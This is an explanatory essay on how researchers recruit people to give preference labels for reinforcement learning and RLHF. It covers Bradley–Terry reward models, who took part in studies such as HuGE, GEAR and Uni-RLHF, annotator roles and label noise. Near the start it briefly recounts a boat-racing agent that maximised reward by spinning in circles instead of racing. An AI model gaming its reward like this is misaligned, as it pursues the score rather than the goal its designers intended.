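# Open recruitment of participants for human preference studies in reinforcement learning

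## Preference labels, reward models and ways of recruiting participants

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in some environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the reward. This is easy for a board game, but nobody knows quite how to write a rule for "walk naturally" or "answer politely", and a careless rule can produce very bad behaviour. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, recall an agent in a boat-racing game that earned the most reward by spinning in a circle, on fire and hitting other boats, instead of racing.

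An alternative is to ask people. Researchers show a person two samples of what the agent did, ask which is better, and train a second program to predict such answers. The agent then learns from these predictions. Paul Christiano and colleagues made this work with deep neural networks in 2017, and companies now train language models in much the same way, using what is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers have recruited people to give these answers by putting up posters, writing to students and listing tasks on crowdwork platforms, and have often accepted almost everyone who came forward. Who comes forward matters because a handful of people may determine how a system behaves towards many others.

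### From a comparison to a trained agent

In one of their tasks, Muslimani and Taylor asked participants to compare clips of an agent learning to swing up and balance a simulated pole that hangs from a pivot. A participant watches two clips, A and B, each about two seconds long, and presses a key for the better one or for a tie. The computer stores the pair with a number, which is 0 if the participant prefers A, 1 if they prefer B, and 0.5 for a tie. This record is called a preference label. The label indicates which clip the participant preferred but not how good either clip is, and early in training both are usually very poor. Lambert makes the same point about written answers in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where he notes that a person may prefer one answer to another even when both are wrong.

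The reward model is a neural network that gives a score to any moment of behaviour. Its scores start out arbitrary. Suppose that its scores for the moments in clip A add up to 1, and those for clip B to 2. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the two totals into a prediction about the participant:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(B) - r(A))}}$$

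Here *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the totals, and *P* is the predicted probability that the participant prefers B. *P* depends only on the difference between the totals. If B's total is 1 higher than A's, *P* is about 0.73.

Training compares this prediction with the label. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the participant's choice, which is about 0.31 for B and 1.31 for A. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty over all the labels collected so far. A choice of B widens the gap between the two scores a little, while a choice of A narrows it by a larger amount because the model had assigned A a lower probability. A tie also narrows the gap.

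The agent then practises, treating the reward model's scores as the true reward. As its behaviour changes, the participant compares new clips of it. In the pole task, one participant gave forty labels in batches of ten, with 20,000 steps of practice between batches, and these labels guided 300,000 steps of training.

For language models, participants compare two written answers to the same question instead of two clips. Lambert describes interfaces with five-point or eight-point scales, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce the rating to a simple choice between A and B before training on it. Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that when several participants judge the same pair, developers also have to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the labels,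 without a separate reward model, but developers still need to recruit the same sort of people to provide them.

The Bradley–Terry formula makes the strong assumption that all participants share one scale of scores. It contains a single function *r*, with no term for who is answering, so it treats disagreement between participants as chance. Suppose that 100 people compare A and B, and 73 choose B. They might all have the same mild leaning, so that any of them would pick B about 73 times in 100, or 73 of them might firmly prefer B and 27 firmly prefer A. The fitted gap between the scores is about 1 in both cases. An agent that maximises the score will choose B every time, which is reasonable if everyone has a mild leaning towards B but a poor outcome for 27 people who firmly prefer A.

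Researchers can apply the formula to one person at a time. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, studied how people want a small household robot to signal what it is doing, with videos on its screen, sounds or head movements. Each of 42 participants ranked five signals from worst to best, ten times. A ranking of five contains ten pairs, so every participant supplied about a hundred comparisons, and Dennler and colleagues fitted a separate reward function to each participant. The random element in the formula then has to account only for one person's inconsistency, but every user must do some labelling. A pooled reward model is fitted to labels from a few people and used for everybody, so it matters who is recruited.

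### Ways of finding participants

The terms for recruitment describe different stages of it, and several of them can apply to one study.

An *open call* is an invitation that anyone who sees it may answer, such as a poster, a listing on a crowdwork platform or a public website. Recruitment is *non-selective* if the researchers then accept everyone who responds and meets basic requirements, such as being an adult. *Screening* means admitting or keeping people only if they pass a test or have a good record of past work. Researchers can use either policy with an open call. For example, a platform listing may be visible to a hundred thousand workers but require an entrance test that most of them fail.

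A *convenience sample* consists of people who were easy to reach, typically students or acquaintances. *Self-selection* means that people decide whether to take part, so participants may differ from those who decline. Any study that asks for consent has some self-selection, but an open call does nothing to limit it, and neither does a demanding task. A later example in this section required volunteers to return to experiments that ran for two or three days each, and people with jobs and children seldom volunteer for studies like that.

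A *stratified sample* has fixed numbers of participants from each group, such as each age band. A sample is *representative* if it matches a named population on named characteristics. Neither property prevents self-selection. A quota of twenty women over sixty may fill with women who enjoy talking to chatbots more than most, even though the sample matches the census on age and sex.

"Crowdsourced" describes work divided among many people who each do a small piece. It doesn't specify how those people were chosen, so it belongs to none of these categories, although writers often use it as if it did. Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular language models. The developer typically buys the labels from a vendor, the two sides agree on long and detailed instructions, and the data arrives in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, at around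 half a million dollars for one of the smaller contracts. Other labels come from customers. ChatGPT has shown users two answers and asked which they prefer, and image generators record which of several pictures a user picks. Nobody recruits these participants, who are simply the users who click. One could fairly call all of this crowdsourcing, so a reader can't tell from the word alone whether a dataset's labels came from vetted staff or unvetted members of the public.

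According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody has released an open language model with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The commercial practice that affects the most people is therefore the hardest to examine, and much of what is publicly known about recruitment comes from academic studies and public datasets.

### What small academic studies report

Many academic studies recruit no participants. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024, leaving out work on language models and papers with no experiments. Only 22 had tested their method on people other than the authors. The usual substitute is a scripted teacher, a program that labels each pair of clips according to the true reward. It is inexpensive and its labels are unaffected by fatigue, but they also don't reflect people's tastes or the mistakes people make when they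 misread a clip.

Of the 22 studies with real participants, 18 reported how many took part, ranging from 4 to 143 with a median of 19. Muslimani and Taylor found that 41% of the studies with participants included non-experts, and that none adequately described its participants, for example by sex, ethnicity or education.

Dennler and colleagues ran two studies. In one, 25 people designed signals for a robot, and in the other, 42 different people ranked them. In *ICPL*, the first entry in the table below, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to guide simulated robots. Their method trains no reward model. A language model writes six candidate reward rules as code, an agent trains on each, and a volunteer watches a video of each result and picks the best and the worst. The language model then revises its code, and the cycle repeats. Yu, Tan and colleagues count five rounds as 49 comparisons.

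| Study | Participants and task | How the researchers found them | Who took part | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 7, chose best and worst videos | Campus posters | Aged 19–30; 2 undergraduates, 5 graduate students | Offered; amount not stated |
| Yu and colleagues | 20, judged the results | Campus posters | Aged 23–28; 3 undergraduates, 17 graduate students | Offered; amount not stated |
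| Dennler and colleagues | 25, designed robot signals | Email, flyers and word of mouth at a university | Students aged 19–43 | Gift card worth 20 US dollars |
| Dennler and colleagues | 42, ranked robot signals | Email, flyers and word of mouth at a university | Students aged 18–32 | Not stated |
| Muslimani and Taylor | 16, compared pairs of clips | Channel not stated; sessions in person | Aged 18–30 (13 people) and 50–70 (3); 12 with a background in AI or machine learning | Not stated |

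The entry conditions that the researchers mention were light. Yu and colleagues required written consent, and Muslimani and Taylor had participants review and sign a consent form before a session of an hour or more. Neither paper describes an entrance test. The posters, emails and flyers were open calls, since anyone who saw them could reply, but recruitment took place on campus, so mostly students saw them.

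### Reliable labels and the right people

Researchers recruiting participants need reliable labels, meaning labels that correctly record the judgement they asked for, and participants who resemble the people the system will serve. These are separate problems, because a careful participant can have unusual tastes and a typical one can press the wrong key. Collecting more labels from the same pool averages out accidental errors but does not correct a systematic difference between the pool and the system's users.

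The study by Yu and colleagues shows both problems, because some of its tasks had a correct answer and one did not. In one task, volunteers said which simulated humanoid ran fastest, and the researchers could check the choice against a score that the volunteers never saw. In the first round, one volunteer picked a runner with a score of 4.5 over another with a score of 5.9. The two ran in slightly different directions, which made their speeds hard to compare on video. The same volunteer's picks still scored higher over the next four rounds (6.1, 6.8, 6.4 and 7.0), because the volunteer only had to reject the plainly bad runs and keep one of the better ones. The researchers had already dropped a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because nobody could tell from the video whether it was following them.

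Real volunteers did worse than a scripted teacher on four of the five tasks with a known score. The largest gap was in a task where a robot hand must turn an object, in which the volunteers scored 10.7 and the scripted teacher 13.2. Not all of that gap reflects poor labels, because Yu and colleagues counted the best score that any run reached for the scripted teacher, but only runs that a volunteer had picked for the volunteers. The results also have little to do with who the volunteers were, since people from other backgrounds would have had the same trouble with the camera angle.

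The remaining task was to make a humanoid jump "like a real human", which has no hidden score to measure success against. The most common behaviour was a jump that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. In one trial the volunteer passed over this jump in the first round, and by the last rounds the humanoid was jumping from both legs with a bend at the hips. Of the 20 people who compared a jump made with human guidance against one made without any feedback, 17 preferred the guided one. All 20 were students in their twenties, as were nearly all of the people who had given the preferences, so the result reflects agreement among students at one university. This is probably harmless for jumping, because people everywhere have seen people jump, but it would matter much more for judging whether a joke was offensive. Yu and colleagues concede that so few participants may not capture the range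 of human preferences.

Muslimani and Taylor are more confident about their 16 participants. They report no significant difference in how well their method worked across sex, age, education or background in computer science, and they take this as an encouraging sign for use by non-experts of all kinds. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. In the pole task, which had seven participants, agents that learned from people with a computing background reached an average final score of 642, while agents that learned from the others reached 328. This gap is not statistically significant, but with margins of error of 238 and 408 points, only a very large gap could have been, so the result is not evidence that a computing background has no effect.

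A similar caution applies to Dennler and colleagues' study. They used the choices of the 25 designers to work out which features of a signal people care about, then showed that those features helped predict the rankings of the 42 other participants. They describe this as transfer to a distinct population. Testing the features on different people is a real test that many studies omit, but both groups came from the student body of a local university through the same emails and flyers. The robot is meant to find misplaced things around the home, and the study does not show whether the features would suit people in their seventies.

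### What participants are there to do

Whether graduate students are suitable participants depends on what the researchers want from them. Coyne distinguishes three roles that participants can play and argues that developers of language models seldom say which one they intend.

In the first role, participants *extend* the designers' own judgement. The designers know what they want but do not have time to judge thousands of cases, so they hire people to answer as they would. Coyne cites a 2020 project by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, who aimed for summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". For this purpose, designers should recruit people who are likely to agree with them, check their labels against a set the designers have labelled, and drop those who disagree too much. Coyne thinks complaints that such a pool is unrepresentative are misplaced, since one would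 expect it to resemble the designers.

Participants may instead supply *evidence*, which gives the designers a reason to listen even when they disagree. Whom to recruit depends on what the evidence is about. If the question is whether a dose of medicine is correct, the designers need people who know about medicine and may exclude those who do not. If the question is what a community finds offensive, expertise doesn't matter, and the natural approach is to recruit a pool that mirrors the community, as in an opinion poll. (Coyne allows that a few people might be unusually good at sensing what others think, in which case designers could recruit them.) Questions about harm share features of both cases. People in a particular situation often foresee harms that outsiders miss, so the pool should be diverse, covering many situations, even if its proportions do not match the population's. A representative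 pool of 100 people might contain only one wheelchair user, or none.

The third role is *authority*. Participants decide a question as representatives, and their decision binds the designers because of who made it, whether or not it matches any independent truth. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. Its authority depends on random, representative selection and on the designers' consent to abide by the result, so a single participant or a self-selected group doesn't have it. One objection is that the designers write the questions, pay the participants and can ignore them afterwards. Coyne replies that governments also set up agencies and then keep their distance from them. This is a fair reply in principle, but it depends on the company actually keeping its distance, and Coyne admits that the necessary consent is seldom explicit.

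The roles also change what disagreement means. If participants are extending the designers' judgement or reporting on a fact, two people who disagree cannot both be right, and a high rate of agreement is a good sign. If they are standing in for a population, disagreement is part of what the study set out to measure, and removing the dissenters loses that information. How developers handle disagreement also affects the reward model. In the earlier example, 73 of 100 people preferred B. If the developers keep all 100 labels, the Bradley–Terry model can recover the 73%. If they first reduce the labels to a majority verdict, the model is trained only on B's win, and training keeps pushing the two scores further apart. Coyne therefore recommends keeping the proportions where the target is a community's standards, and allows a simple majority where it is a fact or the designers' own view.

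Some of the roles that participants can play conflict with each other. A developer who picks people for their agreement with the company cannot credibly present their labels as the voice of the public, because the labels are not independent of the company. Coyne argues that it is easier to combine evidence with authority, as a jury does. Coyne advises designers to stop treating "better" as one question. They can reasonably settle an assistant's tone themselves, using participants who apply the designers' judgement, but should look for knowledgeable participants on drug doses, a cross-section of the community on offensiveness, and a randomly chosen body on whether the assistant should take sides in a political controversy.

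Coyne writes about language models, but the roles also fit the robot studies. Muslimani and Taylor told their participants that the clip with the higher pole was better, and that a pole whirling in full circles was usually worse than one that barely moved. Those participants extended the researchers' judgement, so it hardly matters that 12 of the 16 came from the field of AI. Dennler and colleagues chose to study robot signals partly because they would not have to tell participants what to prefer. Their participants gave evidence about taste, so relying on students limits what the results can establish.

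An open call by itself suits some of Coyne's roles better than others. It can recruit people to extend the designers' judgement, provided that they are then trained or screened. It can also provide evidence about facts if enough respondents know the subject. It provides weak evidence about a community's preferences because participants select themselves, and it is an even weaker basis for authority. An open call may let everyone respond without giving everyone an equal chance of taking part.

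## Two robot-learning studies: acquaintances, paid crowdworkers and specialists

The robot studies described so far had at most 42 participants each, most of them students. For *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023), a team from MIT, Harvard and the University of Washington collected labels from 109 unpaid acquaintances, a more mixed group. The team designed its learning method, HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), expecting many of the labels to be wrong.

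Six of the seven researchers then adapted it for robots that practise without supervision. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) describe the result, GEAR, in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*. They bought labels on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and compared them with labels from specialists. Both studies report success with non-experts, and how far that success applies elsewhere depends on the reasons for it.

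### A question about distance

In HuGE's main experiment with people, participants compared pairs of pictures of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. The arm had to open a sliding cabinet, then a microwave, then a hinged cabinet. Participants read instructions, watched a video of a successful attempt, and clicked on whichever picture showed the kitchen closer to the finished job. A third button let them say they did not know. Torne and colleagues suggested comparing 30 pairs, which took less than two minutes on average, and told participants they could stop at any time. If nobody answered within 30 seconds, the program continued training without new labels.

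The answers are preference labels, but "better" has a narrow meaning here. Participants were not asked whether the arm moved gracefully or whether it should have opened the microwave.

The researchers needed people because the robot had trouble exploring. A programmer can easily write a rule that gives a reward of 1 when all three doors are open and 0 otherwise, but an arm that starts by moving at random will almost never open three doors in a row, so it collects zeros and has nothing to learn from. Writing partial rewards for each step takes a lot of trial and error. The robot can instead seek out states it has rarely visited, but most new states in a kitchen are useless, such as the gripper being somewhere new in the air. A person can tell at a glance that an open cabinet is progress and a new gripper position like that is not.

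### How the labels steer the search

HuGE keeps a record of the states the robot has reached and trains a neural network, the goal selector, to estimate each state's distance *d* from the goal. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as for a reward model, except that a smaller *d* is better.

The program then picks a state from its record for the robot to return to, favouring those with a small estimated distance:

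$$p(s) = \frac{e^{-\alpha d(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{-\alpha d(s')}}$$

The number *α* sets how strongly the goal selector influences which state the program picks. Suppose the robot has reached three states with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 4. With *α* = 1, the program picks them with probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. With *α* = 0, the labels have no effect, and the program picks each state a third of the time.

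The robot travels to the chosen state, which Torne and colleagues call a breadcrumb, and then acts at random for a while. Any new states it reaches go into the record, and the cycle repeats, so the robot gradually explores outwards from places that people thought promising.

The robot learns how to reach these places without using the labels, through a technique called hindsight relabelling. If the robot tries to open the microwave but only pushes the sliding cabinet half open, its actions still demonstrate how to leave the cabinet half open. The program therefore relabels each stretch of experience with the state that the robot reached, and trains the robot's policy (the network that chooses its actions) to repeat those actions when that state is the goal. Once the robot has opened all three doors, even by luck, the policy can be trained to repeat the actions that opened them.

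Torne and colleagues observe that a reward function normally both defines the best behaviour and guides the learner towards it. In HuGE, participants provide only the guidance. The researchers specify the goal themselves by giving the program a description of the finished kitchen.

This limits the harm that bad labels can do. In the example with three states, if mistaken participants had made the best state look the worst, the robot would start from it in about 4% of attempts instead of 71%. This would waste a lot of time, but the robot would still get there and would learn nothing false about how to open a door.

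### Who the 109 participants were

Torne and colleagues describe their participants as "arbitrarily selected" and as labelling "from all over the world". In their appendix, they explain that the participants were unpaid acquaintances of the study's collaborators who were sent a link, which makes them a convenience sample. The researchers call the set-up uncurated and describe no entrance test, so recruitment was non-selective among the people they contacted. Strangers had no way to volunteer, so it was not an open call.

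The 109 participants lived in 13 countries, but 71.6% of them lived in either the United States (45) or Spain (33). Another 9 lived in India and 7 in Germany, and no other country had more than 3. Nobody lived in Africa, South America or Oceania. About a third of the world's people live in India and China, but only 11 of the participants did. The group was somewhat more varied by nationality, with 21 represented, including a few from Latin America. One participant was Black.

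They were also young. Of the 109, 53 (48.6%) were aged 18 to 24 and another 27 were under 35, while only one was 65 or older. Men made up 58.7%. Most participants had degrees, but the exact share is unclear. The education figures add up to 119 answers from 109 people, presumably because some people ticked two boxes. There were 43 ticks for a graduate or professional degree and 37 for a college degree, so between 64% and 73% of participants had a degree, depending on how many of the ten surplus ticks came from people who ticked both.

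"From all over the world" is therefore true only in that the labels came from three continents. The sample looks like the contacts of a few academics, with a third of participants in Spain and two-fifths reporting an advanced degree. It is more varied than a sample of students recruited by campus poster, and it includes 21 people over 45, whom campus studies seldom reach, but it does not represent any identifiable population.

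It is also hard to check whether the participants were "non-experts", because the published tables cover country, nationality, age, gender, ethnicity and education, but not how many participants worked in robotics or computing. A robotics researcher's acquaintances probably included quite a few who did.

### What the acquaintances' labels achieved

The participants supplied 2,678 labels, about 25 each. Robots trained on these labels did better on the kitchen task than robots trained by a scripted teacher. Torne and colleagues suggest that people's answers contained more information than the simple formula that produced the scripted ones.

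This result is plausible because the formula gives credit for the three steps only in order. If the microwave is open but the sliding cabinet is still shut, the scripted teacher gives no credit for the microwave and scores only the sliding cabinet and the arm's distance from it. A person might well count the open microwave as progress. The formula also explains why the result differs from that of Yu and colleagues, whose volunteers did worse than a scripted teacher on most tasks. Their scripted teacher used the same score that they used to measure success, whereas the kitchen formula was a rough guess at progress. Beating such a crude rule does not establish that the acquaintances' labels were especially accurate.

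Torne and colleagues also repeated the kitchen experiment with 1,670 labels from only four people. The labels from 109 people gave better results, and the researchers conclude that more varied feedback does no harm. But the larger group had supplied 60% more labels, so either the number of people or the number of labels could explain the difference. The extra labels may not have mattered much, since in a simpler simulated task the robot learned about as quickly from 5 labels per round as from 100. Still, nobody ran the kitchen experiment with equal numbers of labels from both groups, which would have separated the two effects.

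The evidence that HuGE tolerates wrong labels comes from a separate simulated experiment with no human participants. In a floor plan called Four Rooms, an agent had to travel from one room through two others to reach a goal in the fourth. A scripted teacher calculated two states' distances from the goal, added random noise to them, and chose the state that then appeared closer. More noise slowed learning, but the agent still reached the goal.

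The noise was large compared with the distances. The whole journey was about 1.6 units long and neighbouring rooms were about 0.5 apart, while the noise level went up to at least 1. If a level of 1 means a standard deviation of 1, with noise added separately to each distance, the teacher would have wrongly ranked two states a room apart about 36% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This test is limited evidence about how people's errors would affect training, because its errors were random and tended to cancel out, whereas people often make the same mistake. For example, many people might judge distance in a straight line and prefer a spot just behind a wall to one near the door, and their labels would keep sending the agent to the same dead end.

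Four Rooms is also small. Torne and colleagues tried a search without human guidance there, and it came fairly close to the goal on average. They did not try this search in the kitchen, where there are far more unproductive actions to explore. In principle, HuGE will eventually succeed even with useless labels, but it may take too long to be practical.

### When the labels define the reward

In most uses of preference labels, including the training of language assistants, participants do both of the jobs that Torne and colleagues separate. A mistake in the labels can then change what the system learns to do as well as how quickly it learns.

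In the Four Rooms experiment, for example, a goal selector trained on very noisy labels gave high scores to three separate places, only one of which was the real goal. HuGE sent the agent to all three, and the agent learned a route to each, so it could reach the real goal when the researchers later specified it. An agent that simply maximised the goal selector's score would move towards one of the three places and stay there, and that place could easily be the wrong one.

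Torne and colleagues make this argument from a picture of the learned scores. They also tested a method that maximises a learned reward, based on 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, and it did much worse than HuGE on most tasks. The reason varied from task to task. In a block-stacking task, it finished 6.5 units from the goal on average, while HuGE finished at 0.0. But the same learning algorithm finished 6.6 units away when the researchers gave it the scripted teacher's own formula as a reward. That reward involved no labels, so the labels can't have been the main problem. In a large maze, the learned reward seems to be responsible, because the algorithm reached the goal when it had the formula but ended 18.5 units away when it learned the reward from comparisons. A learned reward can evidently mislead an agent, but these experiments don't measure how much worse the agent gets as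 participants make more mistakes.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct measurement in *PrefMoE*. They took labels that another project had collected from 100 crowdworkers for general use, and reversed an extra 10%, 20% or 30%. They then trained reward models on the altered labels, and trained simulated walking and running robots to maximise the learned rewards. The score below averages six tasks, on a scale where 0 is roughly random movement and 100 is expert performance.

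| Reward model | Score with the original labels | Score with an extra 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| One network that reads whole clips | 77.4 | 57.0 |
| A simpler network that discards suspicious labels | 67.3 | 59.8 |
| Four specialised sub-networks whose scores are blended (Yuan and colleagues' own method) | 84.3 | About 74 |

Every method ended with worse behaviour, whereas in HuGE's test the noise only slowed learning. The size of the loss depended heavily on the reward model. The standard network's score fell by about a quarter, and the score of the network that discards suspicious labels fell by about a ninth. The second network started from a lower score, however.

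Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of people while holding the number of labelled pairs fixed, a control that the kitchen experiment lacked. As the pool grew from 10 people to 100, all the methods that fit a single reward model did worse, especially the standard network. This result is compatible with Torne and colleagues' conclusion that variety does no harm, because the effect of disagreement depends on how the robot uses the labels. If the labels only suggest where to explore, the robot responds to a disagreement by exploring in two places. If they define the objective, a single model fitted to conflicting labels produces a compromise, which the robot then pursues. HuGE therefore offers some reassurance about open calls only to researchers who use the labels in a similar way.

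### Four groups of labellers in GEAR

HuGE assumes that somebody puts everything back after each attempt. This is easy in a simulation, but with a real robot a person has to stand by for hours to return a bowl to its starting place. GEAR avoids this by having the robot alternate between finishing the job and putting everything back.

This means a promising state from an hour ago may be out of reach once the bowl has slid into a corner. GEAR therefore estimates which recorded states the robot can reach from its current position, based on what it has managed before, and uses people's labels only to choose among those. It otherwise uses the labels as HuGE does.

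Most of GEAR's simulated tests used a scripted teacher, but Balsells and colleagues also ran the Four Rooms task with human labels from four sources.

| Source of labels | People | Labels | Labels per person | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid non-experts | 66, after rejecting 12 of 78 | 445 | About 7 | Mechanical Turk |
| Specialists | 29 | 752 | About 26 | A mailing list at the researchers' institution |
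| One non-expert | 1 | 327 | 327 | An acquaintance of the researchers |
| One expert | 1 | 341 | 341 | A person very familiar with the project and its algorithm |

The specialists had no connection with the project. All but one were experts in computer science or robotics, and the exception knew nothing about either field.

Balsells and colleagues screened the Mechanical Turk workers twice. They first required Amazon's Masters qualification, which marks workers whose past answers other clients have mostly accepted. Each worker then answered 12 questions, 4 from a control task with known answers and 8 from the task itself. The researchers kept workers who answered every question and whose control answers were no worse than one wrong and one "I don't know". They paid 50 US cents for the set, which took about two minutes, so the pay was equivalent to about 15 dollars an hour. At 50 cents each,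 paying all 78 workers would have cost 39 dollars before any platform fees.

The control questions were fairly easy to pass by guessing. A worker who clicked left or right at random would have a 31% chance (5 in 16) of making at most one mistake in four questions. If all 12 rejected workers were clicking at random, about five other random clickers probably passed. The questions were probably better at catching workers who had misunderstood the task, since they would tend to get all four wrong, and Balsells and colleagues say the questions were partly meant to find such people. The Masters requirement may have kept out more careless workers, but it also excluded newcomers to the platform.

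The agents learned the task from all four sources. Balsells and colleagues conclude that GEAR can learn from non-experts without any loss of performance.

Mechanical Turk workers also helped train two physical robots. A small wheeled robot learned to cross a furnished room from 453 labels, which 40 workers gave over 8 hours. A robot arm learned to push a bowl across a table from 200 labels, which 22 workers gave in about an hour. Both robots started with about ten demonstrations, which a person had given by remote control. These runs show that crowdworkers can guide a physical robot while it practises, but they do not compare crowdworkers with specialists, since every label came from Mechanical Turk.

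### What the comparison of experts and non-experts can establish

The four-way comparison in Four Rooms suggests that someone training a robot this way can buy a few hundred labels from screened crowdworkers without looking for roboticists. But it is weak evidence for the broader claim that expertise makes no difference to label quality.

The groups differed in more than expertise. The specialists supplied 69% more labels than the crowdworkers, so an advantage for either group could reflect quantity, and a tie might hide a difference in quality. The comparison between one expert and one non-expert used similar numbers of labels but only two people. If the expert had been tired that day, or the acquaintance unusually careful, the result would reflect those individuals more than any general difference between experts and non-experts. (A later section covers other ways that relying on one person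 for hundreds of labels can affect a reward model.) The single expert also knew the algorithm well enough to guess which labels would help it, an advantage the 29 specialists lacked.

The crowdworkers were also a more select group than the general public, or even than typical crowdworkers. They had good records on the platform, and 12 of the 78 failed the researchers' checks. The result therefore applies to screened non-experts and does not show how people recruited through an unscreened open call would have done. HuGE's acquaintances are closer to that case because nobody tested them, but unlike strangers, they had a personal reason to take care.

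A difference would have been hard to detect even in a well-balanced comparison, because Balsells and colleagues judged the labels by how well the agent learned. HuGE had already reached the goal in Four Rooms despite very noisy labels, and GEAR uses labels in a way that also tolerates errors. If the crowdworkers had been wrong twice as often as the specialists, both agents might still have succeeded, differing only in speed.

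More simply, the researchers could have counted how often each group picked the state closer to the goal, since the true distance from every point can be computed in a simulated floor plan. This count would have revealed small differences in accuracy that don't show up in the agent's performance. It would also have given some indication of whether the labels suit methods that are less tolerant of errors.

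A roboticist has no obvious advantage at this task, because seeing that one dot on a floor plan is nearer to a doorway than another requires no knowledge of robots. Expertise should matter when the pictures are hard to interpret, for example if a grip looks secure but would slip under load. In Muslimani and Taylor's pole task, a computing background may have helped, but there were too few participants to be sure. GEAR's comparison doesn't conflict with this, because it used a task in which experts had little to add.

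Later robot studies have mostly looked at related questions rather than open recruitment for preference studies. In *RoboCrowd*, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) put a two-armed robot near a university café for two weeks and let anyone with a university card operate it. A public leaderboard and sweets that people could pick up with the robot helped attract participants, and 231 people responded to this open call. They gave demonstrations instead of preference labels, moving the arms so that a program could copy the movements.

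The visitors' lack of practice did matter here. Mirchandani and colleagues first trained a policy for each of six tasks on expert demonstrations alone. Adding the visitors' demonstrations lowered performance on four of the six. The success rate for picking up one kind of sweet, for example, fell from 42.5% to 25%. The visitors had often grasped at things several times or picked up more than one item, and the policies copied these habits. The visitors' data was more useful when the researchers trained on the mixture first and then on expert demonstrations alone. These policies outperformed the expert-only versions on four of the six tasks.

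This does not repeat GEAR's comparison, because moving a robot arm well is much harder than saying which of two pictures looks more finished. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), which collected demonstrations from non-experts in a public space, also makes the general point that good feedback can be much easier to give than a good demonstration. Still, the café experiment supports the explanation given above for HuGE's success, because novices' contributions did the most damage when the robot imitated them directly and helped more when they shaped only an early stage of learning.

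### Tasks with nearly correct answers

The most important limit on both studies is the kind of question participants answered. In Four Rooms, one state is closer to the goal than the other, and a computer can measure by how much. The kitchen leaves a little more room for judgement, since people might reasonably disagree over whether a half-open microwave is better than a closed one with the gripper already on its handle. But most pairs have an answer that anyone would accept after a moment's thought. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about a fact or extended the researchers' own judgement.

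With questions like these, recruitment mainly affects how many mistakes the labels contain. A student in Boston and a retired farmer in Andalusia may differ in eyesight, patience or skill with a phone, but they agree about what an open door is. If the sample leans towards young graduates in two countries, the robot still learns to open the same three doors. This is why the make-up of HuGE's sample did so little harm. The experiment can't show that such a sample would be harmless elsewhere, such as on matters of taste, where people may disagree without anyone being mistaken.

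HuGE and GEAR would also hide such disagreements if they arose, because the researchers choose the goal and the labels affect only the search for it. If every participant thought a robot should never touch a microwave, their labels might delay the robot, but it would eventually open the microwave anyway. This is a useful safeguard when the participants are strangers and the goal is beyond dispute, but it also means that the robot's success doesn't show whether participants approved of what it learned.

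Judging even ordinary robot tasks involves some taste. In *RoboArena* (2025), a framework for testing robots in the real world, evaluators watched two control programs attempt the same task, estimated how far each one got, and recorded which they preferred. The two judgements did not match in 11% of the comparisons. One evaluator watched both programs almost finish a task, which would be a tie on progress alone, but preferred the one with more decisive movements because the other had got there by chance after several attempts.

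Taste matters more when a robot shares a room with people. In *PlanIt* (2014), an earlier crowdsourcing project, non-expert users watched videos of a simulated robot moving through homes and marked parts of its route as good or bad. A user might mark a stretch red where the robot cut across somebody browsing books, and green where it steered carefully around someone walking. Either kind of route could get the robot to its destination, so users were judging which was considerate. How much space a robot should leave around a person may well depend on a country's customs, or on whether the person uses a walking frame. For that question, it would matter a great deal that only one of 109 participants was over 65.

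## Uni-RLHF: crowd labels collected for other researchers to reuse

The labels in HuGE and GEAR described places that particular robots had reached while practising, so they were of little use for other experiments. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) set out to collect labels that other researchers could reuse. They paid about 100 people to judge recorded clips from 30 tasks, most of them standard tests in the field, and released the labels and their labelling software. Researchers can therefore test new training methods on real people's judgements without recruiting anybody. Such collections were scarce because much of the field had replaced human judges with programs in the years after its best-known early study.

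### From contractors to scripted teachers

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari video games and control simulated robots, using labels from non-expert contractors. A contractor read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Each clip lasted one or two seconds and a typical answer took three to five seconds, so each task took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. Contractors could pick a clip, call the two equal, or say they could not compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out.

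The Bradley–Terry formula assigns almost no probability to an error when two scores are far apart, but a person can press the wrong key even on an obvious pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which changes the predicted probability from *P* to 0.9*P* + 0.05. The prediction for either answer then never falls below 5%, which limits how far one mistake can distort the reward model.

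In the simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on 700 labels from human contractors and compared them with agents trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher that never made a mistake. They also trained agents directly on the true reward, and hoped only to come close to those agents' performance. The agents trained on human labels learned most of the tasks, and on some they did better than the agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that people's choices may produce a better-shaped reward, meaning one that guides the agent more helpfully along the way. A scripted teacher can't add this guidance because its answers come from the true reward.

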